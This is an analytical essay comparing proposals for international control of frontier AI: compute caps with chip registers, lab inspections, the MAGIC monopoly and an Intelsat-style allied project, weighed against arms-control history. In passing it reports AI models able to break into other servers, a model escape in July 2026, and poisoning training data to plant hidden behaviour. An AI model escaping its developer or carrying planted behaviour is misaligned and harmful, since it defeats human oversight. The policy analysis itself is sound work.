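In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation particularly worried about AI causing human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council and try to bring in every other country.

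The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Developers could do training runs below 10^22 FLOP freely. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times as much as the agreement would allow. People could continue to use existing models.

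To enforce these limits, countries would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and put it under monitoring. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them fit in two standard servers. Each chip can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A cluster just below the limit is therefore not very dangerous on its own, though someone could try to combine many such clusters.

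The coalition would gather existing chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for missing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections of suspicious sites. At the monitored facilities, inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China could each verify compliance itself, so neither would have to rely on an international inspectorate.

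A limit on compute would gradually lose its effect if researchers continued to find better training methods. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues cite, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years' time could match one of 10^25 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a few people can develop a useful idea with a small, lawful cluster and leave very little evidence.

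Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the United States would give up its lead, verification might leak sensitive information, and the industry would lose money. The controls could also help authoritarian governments, although Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of this. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now. This differs from the five-year estimate for data-centre verification because the two groups have different aims. Scher and colleagues accept the risk that inspection will expose secrets, while Harack and colleagues want methods that even a military or an intelligence agency would accept.

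The delay since November 2025 has made a halt less valuable. The agreement would leave existing models in use, and by July 2026 some of these could break into another company's servers. A halt would still prevent worse dangers, but it would need to come with much tighter security around existing models.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments could verify a slowdown without waiting for better technology. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. Under their plan, Whole-Lab Inspection, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They would also work beside employees in offices and data centres, where they could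 question people and examine equipment.

The plan uses monitoring that AI companies already do. According to Choussat and Khoja, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments. AI systems could search this material and refer suspicious cases to the inspectors. Hiding a large training run would be much harder than tampering with one sensor, because the company would have to keep months of messages, logs and chip records consistent with a false story and get its engineers to repeat that story in interviews.

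Inspectors with this much access could enforce finer limits than a cap on compute. They could stop AI agents from doing AI research on their own or starting training runs, and limit how long agents work unsupervised. They could allow training that makes models safer or more useful in medicine, while forbidding training that makes them more capable in general. To check this, they would examine the training data and test the model before and after training.

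Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that fine distinctions make violations harder to detect in time. Training that helps a model repair security flaws may also help it exploit them, and a company could argue for months about the purpose of the training. A ban on all training runs above a certain size leaves much less room for such disputes.

The most obvious objection to Whole-Lab Inspection is that China and the United States would learn how each other's companies train their models. Choussat and Khoja reply that this will happen anyway, because employees change jobs and discuss discoveries on internal messaging systems, and governments can bribe staff or break into networks. They have a point, but legal access would still reveal much more. An inspector could read all the code and ask its author to explain it, while a spy obtains fragments and may not know what is missing. Choussat and Khoja do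 not say whether inspectors could read the weights. An agreement would have to prohibit this, since weights are easy to copy.

Inspectors could also miss something important even with all the right records. They would depend on the companies' monitoring systems, and OpenAI's staff missed the significance of early warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors might do better, since finding problems would be their only job and they would have no product to release.

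A government that wanted to cheat might avoid the companies and use a secret military laboratory. To find it, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use for undeclared ones. Inspectors in a known laboratory's offices can establish what it is doing, but only a count of the chips can show that there is no other laboratory, so their plan needs a good chip register as much as MIRI's does.

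Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refused inspection, the other could slow its AI development with export controls, sabotage of its suppliers or cyberattacks on its training runs. One such attack would corrupt the training data to plant hidden behaviour in the model. This seems a dangerous way to make AI safer, because the victim might retaliate, and it might deploy a powerful model without knowing about the fault.

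### Whether major powers have accepted such limits before

Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that major powers have never clearly accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology unless they had something to use in its place. They consider three apparent exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them and that added little to a nuclear arsenal. It provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.
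- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had mostly lost interest in putting them there. It restricted deployment, which is easier to observe than development.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences that did not work well enough to change the balance of power. The United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

Several arms control treaties have set verified limits on the major powers, although Emery‑Xu and colleagues, who list such treaties since 1868, say that none is a precedent for this. They themselves note an "intrusive verification regime" for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, they mention only "national technical means", such as satellites, but START I and New START also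 let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing chemical weapons as well as possessing them, and the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. International inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stocks. They also visit private chemical plants, including plants in the United States and China, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. Major powers have let foreign inspectors into a large commercial industry. But these powers did not depend on chemical weapons. Troops with protective equipment can fight through a gas attack, and countries with nuclear weapons and modern air forces can achieve the same effects in other ways.

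The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows that governments might not use the inspection rights they negotiate. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but none ever has, even though Syria used chemical weapons after it joined.

Under the treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction of the missiles, and for 13 years each side kept a permanent team at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. Both sides could still launch missiles from ships, submarines and aircraft, so this treaty also fits the rule about substitutes. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Harack and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson. They believe new ways of verifying missiles helped make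 the treaty possible, so research on verification may change what governments are willing to negotiate.

The START treaties come closer to an exception, because nothing else can replace a long-range nuclear arsenal. But they limited how many weapons each side could deploy and left both free to develop better ones. Each country also kept enough weapons to destroy the other. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the treaties were possible because this was enough, and AI may have no equivalent point of sufficiency. The limits lapsed when New START expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal.

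Choussat and Khoja regard warhead inspections as the best answer to people who think AI inspection is impossible. For more than two decades, Russian and American inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads, which shows that hostile governments can tolerate foreign inspectors at some of their most sensitive sites. However, an inspector who reads an AI company's code might well learn how to build a better model, whereas counting the warheads on a missile did not teach inspectors how to build a better warhead.

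The claim about precedents holds in its narrow form, but there is less evidence for it than the long list of treaties suggests. Nuclear weapons can replace almost any other weapon for some purpose, so nearly every treaty falls under the exception for technologies with substitutes, which leaves nuclear weapons as almost the only test. AI might be easier to limit because, like biological weapons, it could harm the country that uses it. That risk was part of what made biological weapons unattractive, and a frontier model that escapes its developer's control would pose it too. If leaders came to believe this, they might decide that weaker but controllable models were good enough. The incidents of 2026 have not yet persuaded either the American or the Chinese government to accept a limit.

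### Five tests of an inspection agreement

Emery‑Xu and colleagues say that anyone proposing verified limits has to answer five questions:

1. How soon would inspectors discover a violation?
2. How long is the breakout time?
3. Could other states stop the violator before it succeeded?
4. If the agreement collapsed, would any major power be worse off than before it joined?
5. How could governments get from their present position to the agreement?

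MIRI's plan does fairly well at discovering violations, because any large cluster outside the monitored sites breaks the agreement, whatever its owner is computing. This rule gives as clear a signal as the 1946 ban on unauthorised uranium mines, but without a monopoly. Whole-Lab Inspection should discover violations inside the companies quickly, but it has no equally clear signal for when research within a permitted project starts to go too far.

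Both plans do worse on breakout time, because the chips stay in the country that owns them. A government could expel the inspectors and start training in lawful data centres the same day. Everyone would know, but the violator would already have the buildings, power, chips and staff. Limits on compute would at least force it to start from a less advanced model.

Other states would then have to respond quickly. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of forbidden projects. A training run would usually finish before sanctions hurt a large economy, and an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that states could agree to keep large data centres visible and vulnerable, so that a threat to destroy them would be credible. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly forbade each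 side from hiding its systems from the other's satellites.

A less violent option is a technical lock that would prevent a large training run from starting without every party's consent. The lock would stop a violation in advance, but because the parties distrust one another, each government would need to examine the design closely enough to be sure it worked. That knowledge might also help a government break the lock.

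Whole-Lab Inspection would hurt the country with better methods if the agreement collapsed, because its rival would keep whatever the inspectors had learned. The Soviet Union faced a similar risk under the Baruch Plan. MIRI's plan might expose less about training methods, but the American lead would shrink during the halt. Emery‑Xu and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be easiest to negotiate before one country is far ahead. They also fear that a cap could keep several countries level with each other and just short of a dangerous advance, which would give more governments a reason to cheat.

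Inspection still has a considerable advantage if an agreement fails, because every country keeps its own programme. No country is left, as Iran was, with a share in a plant that another government controls.

The hardest question is how countries would come to accept inspection. Choussat and Khoja expect the political will to come suddenly, after mass unemployment or a serious security crisis. There was some progress in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, but this does not commit either company to letting Chinese inspectors read its code.

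Official and semi-official talks have been much more modest. In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations for preventing accidental war between the US and China. News reports, including The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, described them as nuclear-style safeguards, but they would not create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding independently to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the recommendations.

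Later that month, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The quoted passages mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not inspection. The channel would also work only if officials answered it, and The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military hotline in February 2023, when a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States.

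American experts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants it to work towards safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the talks as an arms control negotiation. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the talks could produce a mechanism for managing crises. That would help after another escape like the one in July, but neither government would learn from it what the other was training.

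The two governments could work on verification hardware before they agree on any limits. If they wait for a crisis to create the political will, they will probably have to choose between inspectors who can read almost everything and an agreement they cannot properly check.

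## MAGIC: one international developer and a ban on all others

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international monopoly on the most advanced AI. The consortium would carry out every training run above a set amount of compute, and its member states would ban all other such runs on their territory. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work.

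The case for MAGIC starts from the concern that a model's abilities may improve quickly during training, so an auditor who arrives when the model is finished may be too late. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want overseers who watch the run continuously and can stop it if dangerous abilities appear. They conclude that all advanced development must move into one centralised facility. This doesn't quite follow, since inspectors with the right powers could also stop a run in a national laboratory. A better argument for a monopoly is that it might be easier to enforce.

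### What the consortium would do

MAGIC's researchers would begin by experimenting with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, rather than by training a larger one. They would look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. Once they had a model that was provably safe and as capable as existing ones, they would slowly build more capable ones. If they could not prove that a model was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for safer designs, and that such designs may perform worse. As a monopoly, MAGIC could accept worse performance more readily than a company with rivals could.

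The facility would be in a neutral country and have no internet connection. Staff would know only their own part of the work and accept monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and would not be allowed to work on similar projects after leaving.

Any state could join, perhaps after the United States and China had led a first group of members. The consortium would begin with narrow systems, which do one kind of task. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. The resulting discoveries, such as new medicines, would cost almost nothing to share, so all members could have them. If the consortium later built safe general-purpose systems, members would use those too and share the profits.

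Sharing discoveries is much safer than sharing models, because a country can receive the formula for a drug without receiving any model weights. To share general-purpose systems, the consortium would have to send copies to its members or connect its own computers to the outside world, and either would weaken its security.

Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that broad membership conflicts with secrecy, and suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up advanced AI without seeing what the laboratory was doing. Eurodif's partners accepted a similar arrangement when they invested in a plant whose technology only France understood, but unlike states under the ban, they could still buy from other suppliers.

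### Stopping first and building later

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, later became executive director of ControlAI and lead author of its plan *A Narrow Path*, according to Wood's *The Narrow Path questions and answers* (2024). The plan is meant to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. States would first stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They would then set up a stable international system, including a global research project called GUARD. They would wait until this system was in place before laying the scientific foundations for very powerful AI under human control, including reliable ways to measure a system's intelligence.

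The main change is that *A Narrow Path* puts off the most powerful systems until the science is ready, whereas MAGIC would start building as soon as the ban took effect. The delay partly answers an objection to MAGIC from supporters of a ban. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a model above the limit, it is dangerous whoever trains it, so exempting an international laboratory permits exactly what the ban is supposed to prevent.

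MAGIC's defenders can reply that a laboratory without competitors would not fall behind by stopping when a test goes badly, and that somebody has to do the research that would allow the ban to end. Both points are reasonable, but much of that research could use models below the limit. Stopping first therefore seems safer, although it delays the benefits that are supposed to persuade states to join.

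### Why a monopoly might need less intrusive inspection

Under a limit on national programmes, states keep data centres that could carry out forbidden training, so somebody has to supervise how they use them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly avoids this by denying everyone else enough chips for such training. Inspectors would track the chips but would not have to judge what each training run was for. Countries could still write code and analyse data at home, as long as nobody could build the most advanced systems without the monopoly's computers.

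Suppose a country has ten data centres, each large enough for a frontier training run. If the country may use them for some kinds of training, inspectors have to monitor the work in all ten and may have to argue about the purpose of a particular run. If the international body owns all ten, its own staff know what each one is being used for, and a satellite photograph of an eleventh is enough to show a violation.

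The version of MAGIC that Hausenloy and colleagues describe would lose much of this advantage because it leaves the chips with their current owners. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would block any training run above the limit, and states would check that other states were enforcing the rule. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require no new monitoring within each country, since cloud providers already track the size of training runs. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust a provider's records, and some providers, such as Google, also build advanced AI. Foreign inspectors would therefore need much the same access as they would to enforce a limit on national programmes.

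Easier monitoring also doesn't require an international developer, since the ban on unmonitored clusters that Scher and colleagues propose gives an equally clear signal. The developer mainly helps by making such a ban more acceptable, because states that give up their own programmes get a share of something in return. Similarly, in 1946 a total ban on uranium mining would have been the easiest rule to police, but the consultants wanted the world to have atomic power.

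### Whether chips are scarce enough

The 1946 plan relied on controlling uranium, which every bomb programme needed and few people had an innocent reason to possess. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since algorithms and data are easy to copy or steal. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, currently produces the machines needed to make the best chips. MAGIC's members would keep a directory of chips and refuse to supply chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

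A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, whereas a country without uranium cannot invent a replacement for it. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that control of the chip supply may depend on China not developing its own production. If China joined the monopoly, inspectors could watch its factories as well. If it stayed out, export controls would slow it down for a while but would also encourage it to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls useless.

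A chip monopoly would also start late, because companies already have millions of AI chips, whereas the world had few atomic plants in 1946. But chips go out of date within several years, while enriched uranium stays usable for longer than any treaty is likely to last. Controlling new chip production would therefore gradually make hidden stocks of old chips less important, unless better training methods made up for their age.

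Another difficulty is that factories in Taiwan, which China claims, make a very large share of advanced chips. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that nobody chose Taiwan with international control in mind, and that the leading powers could easily disrupt its production. An international developer that depended on Taiwanese chips would have a direct interest in the dispute over Taiwan, one of the most dangerous in the world.

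### Whether a violation would be obvious

An unauthorised uranium mine would have been suspicious in 1946 because uranium had few non-nuclear uses. A large data centre usually has an innocent use, such as serving a finished model to customers, so its existence would not in itself be evidence that someone was breaking a ban on frontier training runs.

States could restore the clear signal by giving the international body every large cluster of AI chips. The body would rent computing time to companies and universities, and any other large cluster would be illegal. The body would then control much of the world's computing, including a great deal that is harmless. The consultants of 1946 rejected such total ownership for atomic energy because they thought countries would find it intolerable. Countries would probably find AI even harder to hand over, since far more businesses depend on it.

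A less drastic rule would let countries keep large data centres only if the connections between groups of chips were slow. Inspectors could then check the wiring instead of what the chips were computing. This would preserve some of the monopoly's advantage for as long as large training runs need fast connections.

The warning would also have to come early enough for other states to act. Building a data centre takes much longer than training a frontier model, so a ban on unauthorised construction would give them time. If a government seized a data centre already running on its territory, other states would have much less time.

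### Whether dangerous work can be separated from ordinary work

The consultants divided atomic activities by whether they carried out one of the steps to making a bomb. This was easier because inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

Hausenloy and colleagues would leave alone narrow systems such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection. But a narrow system can also be dangerous, as the North Carolina drug company's search for toxic molecules showed. Emery‑Xu and colleagues accept that if fairly modest AI can help people make biological weapons, controlling the frontier will not be enough and some form of global verification will be necessary.

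MAGIC would also permit general-purpose models below the compute limit. Hausenloy and colleagues describe these models as taking supervised actions and being largely controllable. That description was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now. A model's ability to act alone depends on its size, its later training and the tools it can use. Developers have since put great effort into the training and tools, and the same techniques could make a model below the limit better able to act alone.

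A monopoly on frontier training could reduce the risk that a new and exceptionally capable model escapes its developer, because fewer organisations would train such models. It would do much less to reduce the misuse of smaller models.

### How a fixed compute limit fails

Compute is a convenient dividing line because developers can estimate it before a run begins and chips are hard to hide. However, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, to about a tenth every two years according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite.

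Suppose states decide that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are too dangerous for anyone but the international body. To keep forbidding the same level of ability, states would have to lower the limit at the same rate. After *t* years it would be:

10^25 × 10^(−*t*/2) FLOP

After six years the limit would be 10^22 FLOP, which two standard AI servers could perform in about two weeks. The rule would at first affect a few very large companies, but by then it would affect any organisation that could afford two such servers.

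Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run, by letting it reason for longer before it answers or by combining several models, each trained with less compute than the limit. States could count all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors, but inspectors would then need reliable records of how developers made each model.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the threshold over time, which requires knowing how quickly training methods are improving. An international laboratory would be well placed to find out because its researchers would be working on the same problem. The consultants' argument that a control body should do research therefore applies well to AI.

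The laboratory's own discoveries could also undermine the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to look for ways of getting the same ability from smaller models, which might be easier to understand. They warn that the same techniques could make the largest models much more capable. A leak would also let outsiders do more with the compute they were still allowed to use. They would therefore have the consortium vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. That is sensible, but members could not expect to see all the research they were paying for.

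States could replace the compute limit with a rule about what models can do. For example, they might forbid national programmes from building any model that can break into well-defended computers without human help, however little compute it took to train. This rule would target the danger more directly, but tests can only find an ability once a model has it. Testers could examine copies of the model during training, as MAGIC's overseers would, but they could not test a model they did not know about.

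Combining a compute threshold with tests would probably work better. Developers would have to register any run above a fairly low compute threshold, and tests during the run would determine whether they could continue. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar in 2023, with an international authority inspecting any project above a certain threshold of ability or of resources such as compute. A treaty could also lower the registration threshold automatically each year unless the members agreed to keep it where it was.

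This would be more durable than a fixed limit, but inspectors would again have to judge individual training runs, which a monopoly was supposed to make unnecessary. A monopoly's advantage over inspection is greatest while training dangerous models still requires enormous clusters. Emery‑Xu and colleagues say that nobody knows whether ordinary consumer devices will be able to train such models. If they can, controlling advanced chips will no longer be enough to maintain a monopoly.

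### Absorbing the companies and their chips

In 1946 the US government owned all the large atomic plants and could offer to hand them over, but private companies own most of the chips and models that an AI monopoly would need. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether their plan is politically feasible. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national bans, then turning these into a treaty and creating the consortium.

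The companies have since become harder to absorb. In June 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in filing to go public, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. A government that later banned their most advanced work would have to compensate many investors or overrule them.

The international body could rent AI companies' data centres and hire their researchers rather than confiscate the companies, which could continue to sell products based on permitted models. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that companies have to obey national laws, which makes them easier to control than governments. They doubt that this opportunity will last, since governments are likely to become more involved as AI becomes more powerful.

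MAGIC would find it harder to absorb researchers than equipment. Its own scientists could not do similar work after leaving, but researchers who never joined would still know how to train advanced models, and a government planning a secret programme would want to hire them. MAGIC could offer these researchers good salaries and more compute than they could get anywhere else, though some would still not accept its secrecy.

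### The power of a single developer

A body that alone controlled the most capable AI might use it to dominate its members, or one state might gain control of the body and exclude the others. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect developing countries to be particularly reluctant to trust richer ones with such power. They are partly reassured that an international developer might have no military forces of its own, just as a scientific agency with an atomic bomb would have no way to deliver it.

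This comparison seems too comforting. An AI system can attack computers over a network without missiles or soldiers. If the developer also supplied AI to companies and ministries around the world, those customers would depend on a product the developer could change or withdraw.

A lock that blocks any training run lacking every major power's consent would help here too. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would be more willing to accept such a lock on a third party's computers than on their own. This is an advantage of joint operation over inspection. The lock would prevent an unauthorised run but would not control a model that already existed, so the members would need to protect its weights separately.

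Emery‑Xu and colleagues also suggest putting the computers where any major power could destroy them. This might discourage a state from seizing the laboratory, but an attack on the building would not destroy copies of the weights that the state had already taken out. The location would also let a government that lost an argument inside the organisation threaten to bomb the laboratory. Voting rules would have to make such a threat unattractive, but they could not rule it out.

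### The loss of independent checks

If there is only one advanced laboratory, nobody else can easily repeat its experiments or show that another method is safer. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific leadership. These could test one another's models without competing for customers, though thieves would have more sites to attack.

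MAGIC's secrecy would also make its failures harder to discover. Outsiders, including Hugging Face and journalists, played an important part in exposing what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. A similar mistake might stay hidden for much longer at an isolated facility whose staff could go to prison for talking.

Member governments could reduce this risk by giving a separate group of inspectors full access to the laboratory. The inspectors should report directly to the governments, because the laboratory's managers would have an interest in playing down their own mistakes. Staff would also need a legal way to report concerns to the inspectors. These measures would help, but the inspectors would be checking an organisation that their own governments jointly owned and might want to protect.

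### The lack of a precedent

No group of major powers has ever given an international body a monopoly on a powerful military technology. The United States proposed one in 1946, but the proposal failed. Urenco and Eurodif never stopped other countries from enriching uranium. A monopoly on AI would therefore have no more precedent than verified limits on the major powers' own programmes.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite three precedents, but none fits well. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but industry had safer substitutes. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its height and kept its secrets from the public, but Soviet spies obtained some of them. TRIPS, an agreement on intellectual property, helped poorer countries produce life-saving medicines, but no government was relying on those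 medicines for its defence.

In reply, Emery‑Xu and colleagues say only that AI itself has no precedent, so new political arrangements may become possible. They also think a monopoly might develop without a treaty. AI is expensive to train and cheap to use, which favours large developers, and a leading developer may be able to use its AI to improve faster than its rivals. Atomic technology had no such tendency towards monopoly. But a monopoly that grew out of competition would probably belong to one company or country, which would have little reason to share control.

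### Who has called for an international body

AI companies have recently called for international bodies that would do much less than MAGIC. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the United States could use its lead in AI to help create a global organisation that might include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compares the proposed organisation to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

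OpenAI went further on 8 June, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should eventually coordinate leading AI projects to reduce catastrophic risk. One of the organisation's goals would be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The previous week, Anthropic had said that slowing global AI development would probably be good if it were possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

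Altman and Pachocki do not say how the organisation would make a developer slow down, and they do not propose that it replace OpenAI. Their essay opposes a future in which a few institutions control most AI capability, and it announces plans to automate AI research and give everyone a "personal AGI". MAGIC would forbid OpenAI from building such a system and would concentrate advanced development in a single institution.

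In July Sam Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. This resembles MAGIC's offer of benefits in return for restraint, but companies would still develop the technology. American leadership would also make the forum harder for China to accept.

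The AI Futures Project, a research organisation that publishes forecasts about AI, also wants a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and require more openness from AI companies, but spread power across more companies and countries. Inspectors could therefore have more advanced developers to watch than under MAGIC, which would allow only one.

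## An Intelsat-style project run by allied states

A ban with one permitted developer needs the agreement of nearly every state that could build advanced AI. A few allied governments could start a joint project much sooner, and several writers have proposed one led by the United States. Such a project could end the race between American companies. But China would probably not join, and would face one large, state-backed competitor instead of several private ones.

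The most detailed proposal takes its structure from Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, whose member states jointly owned the first global network of communications satellites.

### Why the United States shared its satellites

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a field in which the United States already led. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount this history and recommend following Intelsat's example in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

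The United States could have built the system alone, and no ally pressed it to share, but it had political reasons to do so. A jointly owned network that served poor countries as well as rich ones would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and would spread American influence. The likely alternative was a private monopoly for AT&T, the American telephone company, which was working on satellites that needed expensive ground stations and had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government also needed some foreign consent, because the network required radio frequencies and ground stations around the world.

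In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other nations. Communications carriers owned half of it and the public owned the other half. The State Department kept the United Nations out of the negotiations, partly because the Soviet Union might have delayed them and poorer countries would probably have asked for one vote each. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

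Intelsat's members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% from other members, so the Americans needed some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, this extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

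European governments accepted a weak position under these terms because the terms were temporary and came with a promise to renegotiate. The governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but did not have the technology, and everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the network, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems.

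Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. National satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to pay for goodwill. Rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

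Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country may share a valuable technology when sharing serves its own purposes, but weaker evidence about dangerous technologies. Joint operation of AI would require the United States to give up its separate programme for the most sensitive uses. Intelsat never required this, because armed forces set up their own classified satellites. Forethought accepts that AI's military importance makes the model harder to apply, and suggests limiting full technological access to a few close allies. Those allies would have more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964, since American AI depends on Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories.

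### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill, a philosopher, turned the model into a full plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that Forethought does not currently plan to pursue. MacAskill published his plan anyway because a political change could leave governments needing a detailed design at short notice.

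He counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He thinks most of the benefit of an international project would come from giving it a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

The first aim matters because AI systems may speed up AI research so much that their abilities improve dramatically within months, which MacAskill and others call an intelligence explosion. A developer without close rivals could pause for a few months at a time during this period and delay or ban the most dangerous uses. Its model weights would also be easier to protect.

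The second aim is why the project has partners at all. A government that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to dominate its own citizens and every other country. MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a majority of the coalition's leaders are much less likely to want this than one particular leader is.

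The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Taiwan is even more important to that industry, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could join as an ordinary member under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps buying its shares cheaply in exchange for providing chip factories. China could also become an ordinary member, but MacAskill does not propose it as a founder because he assumes the United States would refuse.

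### Votes and major decisions

Votes would follow ownership, as they roughly did at Intelsat.

| Owner | Share of the project | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Apparently only if they are members |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

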